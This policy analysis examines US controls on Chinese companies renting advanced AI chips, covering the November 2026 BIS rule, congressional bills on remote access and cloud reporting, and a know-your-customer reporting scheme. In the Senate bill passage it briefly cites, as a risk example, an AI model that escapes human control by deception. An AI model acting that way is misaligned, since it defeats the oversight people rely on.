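| Tencent's rental in Japan (15,000 chips) | No | Yes, at about 50 times the threshold |
| A US provider to ByteDance, Virginia | No | No |

The rule therefore fills much of the gap that INF Tech's case exposed, because Indosat now needs a licence to continue.

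### Data centres in the United States

The last row of the table reflects the scope of the licence requirement. Although the control applies to data centres "wherever located", the requirement covers only exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. None of these takes place when Nvidia sells chips to a data centre in Virginia. A new customer there doesn't trigger the requirement either, because an in-country transfer can happen only abroad.

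BIS evidently intended this. The rule's stated aim is to control computing power in foreign data centres, and in its press release BIS (2026) refers to "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

The omission is large, since ByteDance may be renting about 60,000 Blackwell chips from US cloud providers by the end of 2026, 200 times the threshold. Renting those chips in Malaysia would require a licence unless they were used for recommendations, but a provider renting them out in Virginia doesn't have to identify ByteDance as the ultimate parent, add up the chips it rents or report anything to BIS.

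The rule also doesn't cover data centres that Chinese companies build for themselves in the United States. BIS describes the new control as a logical extension of its restriction on selling chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad, which has the same gap. A Chinese company's US subsidiary can buy advanced chips for use in the United States, so it would be odd if the export rules stopped it from renting them there.

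The rule gives Chinese companies a reason to move their rentals to the United States. Such a move might suit US intelligence agencies, but it would do little to slow Chinese AI development. It would also increase the share of China's remote access that comes from US data centres, currently 13%, and BIS would receive no regular information about those rentals.

### Two earlier schemes

BIS had previously tried to control overseas data centres by approving their operators in advance. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created the Data Center Validated End User program on 2 October 2024. The program was meant to build "trusted ecosystems" for the responsible use of advanced chips, in response to concern that foreign adversaries were seeking computing power.

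A data centre that passed BIS's review could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, the operator had to accept visits by US officials and give BIS information about its customers and security. The review looked at the operator as a whole, so BIS could ask about customers from any country and rentals of far fewer than 758 H100s.

The program was a weak source of information because it was voluntary. An operator that didn't want to discuss its customers could apply for ordinary licences instead, or build in a country where it didn't need one. The operators most willing to apply to the program would probably have been those with the least to hide. The November rule requires less information, but it applies to every foreign operator that uses the covered chips.

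The AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*), which BIS published on 15 January 2025, was much broader. It controlled exports of advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, the parameters of the most advanced closed models. It also limited how many chips most countries could import. The 790 million TPP cap that Rhodium Group converted into about 50,000 H100s was one of these limits.

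The Diffusion Rule also changed the Data Center Validated End User program. A company from the United States or a close ally could get a single approval to build data centres in most of the world. To keep it, the company had to hold at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. It would have had to account for its chips by location, so BIS would have known how much computing power the largest cloud companies owned and where. The percentages didn't depend on who rented the chips.

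| | Data Center Validated End User program | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Can BIS trust this operator? | How many chips should each country have? | Does this data centre supply Chinese companies? |
| Who had to take part | Operators that applied | Exporters worldwide | Exporters and operators abroad |
| Information about customers | Part of the application | Part of the application for approved operators | Collected by the operator, sent with a licence application |

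BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and announced in May 2025 that it would not. The November 2026 rule formally removes the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model parameters.

The semiconductor industry's main complaint about the Diffusion Rule was that it was too broad. In its comments, SIA (2025), the trade association for US chip companies, objected to country quotas and to controls on mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". The November control on remote access addresses much of this because it has a minimum size, an exception for one use and no quotas. The objection is still partly valid for the licence requirement for the five countries, which applies to a Malaysian university with a few dozen chips as well as to a company like Aolani.

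### Is remote access an export?

According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to export rules, and it repeated this in 2014. BIS also took the view that a company did not export a program by letting foreigners use it on a US server, provided they couldn't download it and received no code or controlled technology.

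BIS had previously said it didn't regulate remote access to chips. It can now require a licence because the new rule regulates the chips themselves. BIS has long restricted exports according to what the recipient will do with them, and the rule adds renting the chips to Chinese companies to the restricted uses. Wiley concludes that the rule materially narrows BIS's earlier position but doesn't, on its face, entirely overturn it.

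This reasoning is strong for new shipments, because an exporter who knows that a data centre will serve a Chinese developer can apply for a licence or decline the sale. The reasoning is weaker for chips that an operator bought legally years ago, where the supposed transfer is only a change in who logs in. The operator may also have relied on BIS's published advice. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

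BIS also issued the rule without first asking for comments. Johnson reports that it relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act exempts export controls from the usual rulemaking procedures and most court review, so an objection to the procedure alone would probably fail. Bills in Congress would give BIS clearer authority over remote access, which would make the broader legal argument less important.

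### The cost to operators

Morrison Foerster expects the rule to have major effects on many industries, and identifies the threshold and how it combines data centres as key issues for companies to raise with BIS. An operator that separates its Chinese customers' machines from the rest loses some of the efficiency of cloud computing, because it can't lend idle chips in one group to customers in the other.

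Checking large customers should cost little by comparison. At $2 an hour, 758 H100s bring in about $13.3 million a year. An operator can afford to spend several days finding out who owns a customer of that size, and already has commercial reasons to do so. Checking small accounts could cost more in total if BIS adopts the combined reading. BIS could greatly reduce that cost by letting operators ignore customers with only a few chips, but it would then need to stop large customers from opening many small accounts.

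The larger cost may be lost business. An operator that built a data centre mainly for one Chinese customer can't easily replace that customer by February. If BIS refuses a licence, the operator could be left with hundreds of millions of dollars of equipment and no tenant. BIS would reply that this is the purpose of the control, and that these operators knew they were supplying companies that could not buy the chips themselves.

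### Can BIS enforce it?

The number of licence applications should be manageable. If Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100-equivalents and 13% of them are in the United States, 870,000 are abroad. Even if every rented cluster were exactly at the threshold, there would be about 1,150 of them. Most of the computing power is probably in much larger clusters. ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani, Tencent's in Japan and INF Tech's in Jakarta total about 135,000 H100-equivalents. The number of data centres that need a licence is therefore more likely to be in the dozens or low hundreds.

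Finding operators that don't apply will be much harder. Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). A company with that business has a strong reason to avoid learning too much about a customer's parent company. BIS would need contracts, emails or account records from another country to prove that it did so deliberately.

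BIS can ask exporters which data centres received large numbers of chips, then ask those data centres whom they serve. It can also put pressure on governments. The rule includes a warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Such threats might persuade Malaysia or Thailand to help with inspections, but BIS would still need to know which data centres to inspect. US officials disclosed Moonshot AI's use of a cluster in Thailand only after the company had released the model it trained there.

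There is also some doubt about how willing BIS is to use its powers. In its press release, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted the rule until the White House forced it to publish. A week earlier, TechSpot reports, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce had obstructed action on Megaspeed for months.

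Bessent was a party to the dispute, so his account isn't neutral, but it makes McGuire's reading plausible. A reluctant BIS could weaken the rule by granting most applications. Chinese companies could then keep renting the chips, but BIS would still learn who was renting them and how many, because operators must describe a rental before BIS can approve it.

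## Bills in Congress on cloud access and voluntary reporting

Two bills in Congress would change the law for cloud providers with chips in the United States, which BIS's November rule doesn't cover. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a licence for using controlled technology over a network. The Cloud Security Act would let providers tell the Commerce Department about customers they suspect of misuse, which a 1986 privacy law largely forbids. Neither bill would itself require providers to report their customers, and neither had become law by early December 2026.

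### Why renting a chip was not an export

BIS's earlier position that renting out computing power isn't an export is based on three advisory opinions. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises them.

In 2009, BIS concluded that when a customer uses rented computing capacity to produce controlled technical data and then sends the data abroad, the customer, not the provider, is the exporter. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can also count as an export to that person's home country. But in its 2011 opinion, BIS decided that providers don't need an export licence for foreign IT workers who can see customers' data, because the provider isn't the exporter. The 2014 opinion covered programs that people use on a server without downloading them.

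All three opinions are about who exports data or software. A rented chip stays in the data centre, so on this reasoning nobody exports it. Latham & Watkins notes that the opinions depend on their particular facts and that BIS never meant them as complete rules for the cloud.

According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, BIS guidance warned that some remote access could already require a licence under "catch-all" controls, which depend on who will use an item and for what, such as a weapons programme. The November rule goes further for data centres abroad, but it applies only if the chip has left the United States. Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsors the Senate bill, complained that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for remote access. That is still broadly right for rentals of chips in the United States, though it is now too broad for data centres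 in places such as Malaysia.

### The House and Senate definitions

The House first passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the bill stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced it in April 2025 as H.R. 2683. McCormick and three other senators from both parties introduced their own version, S. 3519, in December 2025. The House passed H.R. 2683 by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

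Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee. The House bill was still there in June 2026, according to *Remote Access Security Act*, a page on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup. If Congress doesn't pass the bills before its term ends on 3 January 2027, they lapse and sponsors have to reintroduce them. Sponsors can sometimes save a stalled bill by attaching it to a larger one, such as the annual defence bill.

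The House's *Remote Access Security Act* and the Senate's bill of the same name (2025) would give BIS very different powers. The table compares them.

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips |
| Service | Any network connection, including the internet or a cloud service | Infrastructure as a service |
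| User | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| What the Commerce Secretary must find | Use of the item "could pose" a serious risk | Use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | After ten years |

Rowan, the invented Singaporean company with a minority Chinese investor, is a foreign person, so the House text would let BIS regulate its rentals. The Senate text would not, because Rowan has neither its headquarters nor a parent company in any of the four countries. Both texts would apply if ByteDance engineers in Beijing used chips in Virginia, but only the House text would apply if Chinese engineers on temporary visas used the same chips from California.

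US export law generally doesn't treat a company incorporated in the United States as a foreign person, whoever owns it. If ByteDance's US subsidiary rented a cluster in Virginia and only its American staff in California used it, the House text would probably not apply because the user isn't foreign. Under the Senate text, the parent company matters, but that text would not apply either because nobody would be using the chips from abroad. ByteDance could then send the finished model to Beijing, and BIS would have to rely on other rules to stop it.

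The risk test may matter more than the definition of a customer. The Senate's examples of a serious risk include training an AI model that makes weapons of mass destruction substantially easier to build, or that escapes human control by deception. BIS might struggle to show that a use of chips "has demonstrated" such a risk before anyone has trained the model. The test would be much easier to meet if one harmful case were enough to justify restricting the same chips for every Chinese customer, but the text is unclear on whether it would be. The House's wording, "could pose", is far better suited to a control meant to prevent harm.

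The problem with the House's wording is its breadth. Its definition includes "negligent" access and isn't limited to AI or even to listed technology. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access and Security Act* (2025), was broader still. Its basic definition had no risk test, and a clause allowed BIS to add other forms of access. Latham & Watkins notes that the passed text leaves BIS to decide which items to control, who needs a licence and how to judge applications. BIS could therefore write a narrow rule for large AI clusters or a much broader one.

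### Adding managed platforms

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues in its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's definition of a cloud service is too narrow. A managed platform, where the provider runs the machines, can use the same chips as a bare rental. If BIS could control only bare rentals, a Chinese developer cut off from them could move to a managed training service, perhaps from the same provider.

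IAPS would therefore add platform as a service, including any managed service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. It would also keep the Senate's limit to items on the Commerce Control List, so that BIS wouldn't gain power over every ordinary online service.

This change is sensible because the export restrictions apply to the chips, so it matters little who administers the operating system. The word "operate" needs more careful drafting. It clearly covers a customer who uploads its own model and runs it for its users, but it might also cover one who only sends questions to a provider's finished model, which most people would call software as a service.

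IAPS says the House text already appears to cover software services, which could let BIS control foreign access to US AI models. This issue came up in 2026, when the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter did not make clear whether using a model over the internet counted as an export or transfer, and Anthropic shut off access. IAPS suggests that Congress could use the bill to define what BIS may control, instead of leaving BIS to adapt powers written for something else.

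### What BIS would learn from licences

Neither version of the Remote Access Security Act creates a reporting duty for cloud providers. Both would let BIS write rules, require licences and punish violations. BIS would learn about customers mainly from licence applications, as it does under the November rule for data centres abroad.

The new power could still give BIS a lot of information. Tan expects that, if BIS used it, providers would have to check that their buyers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed. If BIS applied its existing limit of 12 million TPP to data centres in the United States, Northgate would have to find out which of its large customers in Virginia had Chinese parents. A licence application for ByteDance's estimated 60,000 Blackwell chips would also provide the provider's own number, replacing an estimate that now ranges from 10,000 to 200,000.

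BIS would not automatically learn about customers from other countries or about Chinese rentals below the limit. The public would learn very little, because both texts extend the confidentiality of export licence applications to applications for remote access.

The Senate text would require Commerce to publish a report within a year on how the law was working, after consulting the public and holding a roundtable with industry. The required topics include privacy, compliance costs and the speed of licensing. Commerce could include the total computing power it had licensed but wouldn't have to. The Senate text also adds remote access to an existing annual report to Congress on export controls. The House text requires Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules, in secret if necessary.

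### The Cloud Security Act

The second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), H.R. 9546, covers information that providers want to volunteer. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, announced it on 26 June 2026. According to the official record, it was introduced on 30 June and went to the Judiciary Committee the same day.

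The bill would let cloud providers report to the Commerce Department suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer. It would do this by amending the Stored Communications Act. The official record cites the act's two lists of when a provider may disclose customer information, one for customers' content and one for records about customers, so the bill seems to add an exception to both.

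Moolenaar said in the same announcement that the legislation "will require" providers to protect their products by verifying users' identities, but his co-sponsor described voluntary reports. Moolenaar's description fits a different draft that Gottheimer prepared in January, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026).

The January draft would have made US infrastructure providers verify their foreign customers. If a customer was associated with a "specified foreign entity" (a tax-code term that includes Chinese companies), the provider would have had to send the verification to the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department would have reported to Congress annually for five years on what percentage of customers were such entities.

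That percentage would have been a poor measure of how much computing power Chinese customers used. If a provider had 1,000 customers and ten were Chinese, it would report 1%, even if one of those ten rented half its chips. But the draft would at least have required every US provider to check for Chinese customers. The June bill drops that requirement and only permits providers to report.

### What the Stored Communications Act forbids

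Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 and last amended its section on voluntary disclosure in 2018. The act protects customers of a "remote computing service", which *18 USC 2711* defines as providing computer storage or processing to the public over an electronic communications system. Renting out chips over the internet fits that definition well.

Some rentals may fall outside this act. A company that leases its only data centre to one chosen customer isn't obviously serving "the public", and a landlord that supplies only floor space, power and cooling isn't supplying processing. Such companies might already be free under this act to tell the government about their tenants.

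For covered providers, the act distinguishes content from records. Content includes what a customer stores or processes, which for an AI developer probably means its code, training data and model. The provider may not knowingly give content to anyone unless an exception applies. Records are other information about the customer, such as its name, its bills and presumably the readings from the chips it uses. The provider may not give records to a government body unless an exception applies, but it may give them to anyone else.

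The act would allow Northgate to tell a newspaper how many chips Rowan rents, but not to tell BIS. Contracts and privacy policies would often still prevent the disclosure to the newspaper.

FindLaw's copy of the act lists the exceptions for records. A provider may give them to the government:

- when legal process such as a subpoena requires it
- with the customer's consent
- when disclosure is necessary to provide the service, or to protect the provider's own rights or property
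- in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

There is also an exception for reports of child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, and another for certain foreign governments' orders.

None of these clearly covers a provider that merely suspects a paying customer of working for the Chinese military. The provider could report someone who attacked its systems or paid with a stolen card, because that harms the provider, but a customer who pays for 5,000 chips and trains a model on them doesn't harm it in that way.

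Consent is more promising, because Northgate could refuse to rent Rowan 40,000 chips unless the contract allowed reports to Commerce. The contract would then give Northgate the permission that the Cloud Security Act would give by law. But Northgate might lose the sale to a provider that didn't require this, and it couldn't easily add the clause to contracts it had already signed. It is less certain that a small customer's acceptance of a website's standard terms would count as consent.

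Licences avoid most of this difficulty, because a customer that needs one to keep its chips has a strong reason to let the provider send BIS the necessary details.

### Voluntary and compelled disclosure

The Cloud Security Act would let the provider decide whether to contact the government. Under compelled disclosure, the provider must hand over the information the government demands. The U.S. Code (2010) sets out how much legal process the government needs for different kinds of information. The table applies the rules to Northgate and Rowan.

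| Northgate's information | Can Northgate volunteer it to Commerce now? | What can compel it |
|---|---|---|
| Rowan's name, address, means of payment, session times and types of service | Only under an exception | A subpoena |
| Power use and readings from individual chips | Only under an exception | Probably a court order or warrant |
| Rowan's code, data and model | Only under an exception | A warrant, or a subpoena or court order with notice to Rowan |
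| Total chips reserved by all Chinese-owned customers | Probably, if the total doesn't identify a customer | A reporting rule, if BIS has the power to make one |

The number of chips probably falls between the first two rows. A subpoena covers the "types of service" a customer used and how long its sessions lasted, which might reveal the kind of machine and the hours of use. The act dates from 1986, before 40,000-chip clusters existed, and has no category for the quantity of computing power.

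A court order is also difficult to get, because the government has to show that the records are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation, and renting chips in Virginia to a Chinese company is generally legal. The Remote Access Security Act would change this indirectly, by letting BIS require a licence for such rentals. If BIS did so, wilfully operating without a licence could be a crime, and investigators could seek orders for the records. BIS's existing powers to demand records and issue subpoenas would also apply to remote access.

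The total in the last row of the table is the figure that would most improve estimates of Chinese rentals. A provider may be able to publish it without any change in the law, because it isn't plainly a record about any one customer. But ByteDance accounts for most Chinese rentals in the United States, and a provider whose total consisted almost entirely of chips rented to ByteDance would in effect be disclosing ByteDance's records.

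The best argument for the Cloud Security Act is that a voluntary report can alert the government to a customer it has never heard of, whereas a subpoena also requires it to know whom to ask about. Current law makes it safer for providers not to report voluntarily, because customers can sue over unlawful disclosures, while a provider that obeys a valid subpoena has legal protection.

The bill gives providers no reason to look for suspicious customers. A provider has the least incentive to report its largest customers, and "misuse" is hard to define when the rental itself is legal. If Commerce received 40 reports in a year, all from two providers, it couldn't tell whether the other providers had no suspicious customers, hadn't checked, or had stayed silent to keep the business.

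The rules on child sexual abuse material show how Congress could make reporting mandatory. One law requires providers to report such material when they find it, and the Stored Communications Act has an exception that permits those reports. Mandatory reporting on compute would need both a requirement and an exception, but the Cloud Security Act contains only the exception.

### The case for leaving rentals open

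If US providers turn Chinese customers away, those customers may go elsewhere. Tan reports the argument that the cost of checking customers could push data centres in Southeast Asia towards Chinese chips, and perhaps towards Chinese technical standards. The region's market for leased data-centre space should grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. Nvidia also argues that foreign developers who use American computing power come to depend on American technology.

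For now, though, Chinese companies would find it hard to replace everything they rent. The November rule already restricts foreign clouds that use advanced US chips, so a customer trying to avoid licences would need Chinese chips. Tan notes that Chinese suppliers are severely short of AI chips to export. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 900,000 in all the chips that Chinese companies have made. The argument will become stronger as Chinese production grows.

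Another reason to wait is diplomatic. The United States can cut off cloud access quickly if Chinese AI becomes more threatening, but it can use the threat of a cutoff only while China still has access. China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the US defence industry needs. Supporters of controls reply that rentals weaken America's bargaining position over chip sales, because a company that can rent the best chips cares less about buying slightly worse ones. Tan adds that passing the Remote Access Security Act could give the United States leverage even if BIS never used the power. The case for waiting is therefore about when to write the rules, and it is a fairly weak argument against giving BIS the authority.

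Tan also mentions doubts about whether individual rentals are large enough to matter. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model, on this view, but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. That is an exaggeration. The cluster equals about 5,800 H100s. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit precision, it could perform

$$5{,}800 \times 3.15\times10^{7} \times 9.89\times10^{14} \times 0.4 \approx 7.2\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

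in a year. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The cluster could also supply the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for training V3 in about 20 days. INF Tech would train more slowly than a leading laboratory and have much less room for experiments, but it could train a serious model.

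### What intelligence agencies might already see

The hardest argument to assess is that renting chips to Chinese companies is useful to US intelligence. If ByteDance trains on chips that a US company operates, agencies may be able to use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to learn what it is doing. They would lose that source if ByteDance moved to a Chinese cloud.

This access may extend to data centres outside the United States. A 2018 amendment to the Stored Communications Act made clear that providers must hand over data they control even when they store it abroad. The same reasoning might help agencies obtain Oracle's records of its Malaysian cluster, but not the records of INF Tech's provider, which was Indonesian.

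Surveillance is a poor substitute for a list of cloud customers. Agencies must choose a foreign target before they can collect information on it, so they could watch ByteDance but might never think to watch a small Singaporean company with a hidden Chinese owner. Confidential computing could also hide the contents of a training run. Officials deciding on export licences may not be able to use secret intelligence openly, even when it contains the information they need.

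Chinese companies seem to prefer data centres outside the United States, so it is doubtful that their most sensitive work is on American clouds. The intelligence value of what agencies can still see is secret, and Congress would need a classified briefing to weigh it. Without one, it would be unwise to treat that value as either decisive or worthless.

### Objections to reporting

Most of these arguments are against taking chips away from Chinese companies, and they are much weaker against requiring providers to report who rents the chips. Under a reporting requirement, the customer keeps its cluster, the US provider keeps the revenue, and the government can still restrict access later. Reporting would also help the government decide whether a restriction was worth the diplomatic harm.

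The argument about losing sight of Chinese developers mostly favours reporting, because reports would give the government information about them without surveillance. Some customers would leave to avoid the reports. But the most secretive Chinese companies have probably left US data centres already, and a customer with a multi-year contract can't quickly move work that runs on tens of thousands of chips.

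Reporting also raises objections. A German car maker might not want the US government to know when it trains a new driving system, and a European cloud company could advertise that it sends no such reports. A leak of the reports could reveal a developer's plans to its competitors. Under a voluntary scheme, a provider could also report an innocent company because its founder has a Chinese name.

The Cloud Security Act seems to make that last risk worse because it covers content as well as records. A provider could give Commerce a customer's code or data on suspicion alone, without a judge reviewing the evidence. Congress could avoid most of the harm by limiting the new exception to the customer's identity, who owns it and how much computing power it uses. If those facts justified a closer look, investigators could seek a warrant for the rest.

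## A bank-style scheme for reporting large compute customers

US banks check who their customers are, find out who owns them and send the government millions of reports a year. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. It is still the most detailed design for such a scheme, but under it providers would report only high-risk customers. Later proposals add regular reports on large customers in general.

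### Egan and Heim's scheme

The duties would apply once a customer's total compute use passed a threshold measured in operations. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of roughly the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models in 2023, with government and industry reviewing the threshold regularly. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. At $2 per H100-hour, that would now buy 25 million H100-hours, enough for about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation in 16-bit precision.

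The provider would track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings, for example at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect this to be rare, because customers who spend tens of millions of dollars usually negotiate with a sales team first, and most customers use far less or far more than the threshold.

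A reporting threshold based on a customer's total compute, with no time limit, would eventually cover customers that had never trained a large model. A company that rented 1,000 H100s would reach 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in about three years. A threshold for use per quarter or per year would avoid this.

For customers above the threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number or similar identifier, and the names of directors and senior managers. For each beneficial owner, it would collect a date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number. It would check these details against government registries, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and look into anyone the customer sublet it to.

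The provider would keep records of the large customers it accepted or refused, and report those that matched a "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim's suggested warning signs include being on a US blacklist, unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, and a request for much more compute than current leading models need. OpenAI or Anthropic would meet the last criterion whenever they planned a much larger model, so providers would also report some ordinary frontier development to the government.

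A new unit in the Commerce Department would set the threshold and the risk profiles. It could make spot checks, fine providers and order them to cut off a customer, and it might pay whistleblowers. Egan and Heim thought an executive order could create the scheme. An order could plausibly require the checks and records but not the reports, which would conflict with the Stored Communications Act.

### Regular reports and moving thresholds

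*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes adding a twice-yearly report. Providers would send BIS or an accredited auditor the total operations each large customer had used, with billing and utilisation records to support the figure. A provider that couldn't measure utilisation would assume a standard value. The proposal is intended for limits that BIS might place on foreign providers, and would cover customers in high-risk countries who use more than a set number of chip-hours in a quarter.

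Chip factories already have a similar duty. BIS requires them to send quarterly reports with know-your-customer information on some of the chip designers they manufacture for. Reports from cloud providers would extend this practice to the companies that rent the finished chips.

Setting the threshold is harder. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that a threshold for checking customers could follow annual compute production, which would keep the number of covered customers from growing too large. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) worry that better training methods will make any fixed threshold outdated. They suggest adjusting it when a new model matches an earlier one's performance with less compute.

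These adjustments can conflict, because a growing supply of chips is a reason to raise the threshold and better training methods are a reason to lower it. Adjusting for the supply of chips makes more sense for a list of the biggest users. A system meant to stop dangerous training runs, which is what Al Ramiah and colleagues want, would have to adjust for better training methods.

### The banking rules

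The banking rules come from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, administers them. The table shows the four main duties and the closest equivalent of each for compute.

| Duty | What a bank does | Equivalent for a cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Verifies who is opening an account | Verifies which company is renting the chips |
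| Beneficial ownership | Identifies the people who own or control a company | Traces the customer to its owners and ultimate parent |
| Currency transaction report | Reports cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day | Reports every customer above a set number of chip-hours |
| Suspicious activity report | Reports suspicious transactions, generally of $5,000 or more | Reports a customer whose use doesn't fit its stated business |

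Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce banks' reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties for that year.

FinCEN has relaxed the ownership checks. A 2016 rule required banks to identify and verify a company's owners every time the company opened an account. FinCEN lifted that requirement in February 2026, Mondaq's *FinCEN Eases Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements* reports. In November it proposed a rule to end the repeat checks. *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (Gayed, 2026) says the rule would affect 14,554 institutions and about 5.46 million account openings a year. Cloud providers could likewise check a large customer's owners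 once, then again if something suggests the owners have changed.

Egan and Heim hoped that a new rule requiring companies in the United States to report their owners to FinCEN would make shell companies less of a problem for these checks. But in 2025 FinCEN limited the rule to foreign companies, according to PolicyRisk's *New Rules Proposed to Fight Money Laundering Better*. American shell companies therefore no longer have to report their owners, so a cloud provider would have to identify those owners itself.

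The government is still revising and extending the banking model. In April 2026, FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) proposed to "fundamentally reform" financial institutions' anti-money-laundering programmes. Two months later, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), from FinCEN and the bank regulators, proposed customer identity checks for a new industry, companies that issue digital tokens tied to the value of a currency.

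### How many bank reports anyone uses

In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which cover cash. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), from Congress's auditors at GAO, found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to access only about 5.4% of the currency transaction reports filed from 2014 to 2023.

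One reason is that the $10,000 threshold has not changed since 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO calculates that an adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Even doubling the thresholds would have cut banks' cash reports by 65% and their suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018, according to a FinCEN analysis that GAO cites in a separate report.

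A report that nobody has opened can still be useful, because a complete database helps investigators who search it for a name. According to FinCEN, the main subject had a cash report on file in 66.8% of the investigations that the tax agency's criminal investigators opened in 2025. But only 11.7% of their investigations started from a bank report of any kind. Of those, 89.3% started from a suspicious activity report and 9.2% from a cash report. About 10.4% of all their investigations therefore started from a suspicious activity report and about 1.1% from a cash report, although banks file more than four times as many cash reports as suspicious activity reports.

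The IRS says the cash reports its investigators used had median amounts between $12,000 and $12,543. Most cash reports are for amounts far below $72,880, so a low median among the useful ones is to be expected. It doesn't show that small transactions are especially revealing, which limits its use as an argument against raising the threshold.

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. FinCEN's 2024 budget was much smaller, at $229 million. The $40.7 billion covers much more than reporting, including checks on very large numbers of customers, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a scheme for a few thousand compute customers.

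### Where compute differs from money

Large compute customers are much easier to find than money launderers. A criminal can deposit $9,000 at any of thousands of bank branches, but few companies can supply 5,000 connected H100s, and their sales staff will know who asked for them.

Banks have an easier task in other ways. Both banks involved in a payment have a record of it, but a cloud provider has no record of the chips its customers rent elsewhere. Money laundering is also a crime that specialist investigators have studied for decades, whereas renting chips is usually legal and no agency has comparable experience policing it. Cloud providers also have few known cases from which to learn what a suspicious customer looks like.

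Inflation also makes a fixed $10,000 threshold lower in real terms each year, so banks report more and more unremarkable transactions. A fixed compute threshold would likewise cover more unremarkable customers as chips become cheaper, but it would also miss more of the capable models as developers learn to train them with less compute.

### Five kinds of report

A compute scheme could produce five kinds of report, and the government could adopt any of them without the others.

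| Report | Fields | Frequency | What a regulator would learn | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential totals by customer country | Country of the ultimate parent, number of customers, chips reserved, chip-hours, region of the data centre | Quarterly | How much compute Chinese-owned companies rent, and where | Little, unless one customer dominates a total |
| Register of large customers | Legal name, shared identifier, parent, whether it resells, chips reserved, chip-hours | Quarterly | Who the biggest users are, and their totals across providers | Each customer's capacity and growth |
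| Notice of a very large training run | Developer, expected operations, dates, sites, a contact for safety questions | Before each run | Which large models are coming, and when | Unannounced products and release plans |
| Suspicious activity report | Customer, what raised the suspicion, compute used | When a provider becomes suspicious | Leads on customers it had not thought to check | Customers who may be innocent |
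| Published statistics | Totals by country, region and size of customer | Yearly | Little that is new to it, but the public would learn a lot | Very little, if the agency withholds revealing figures |

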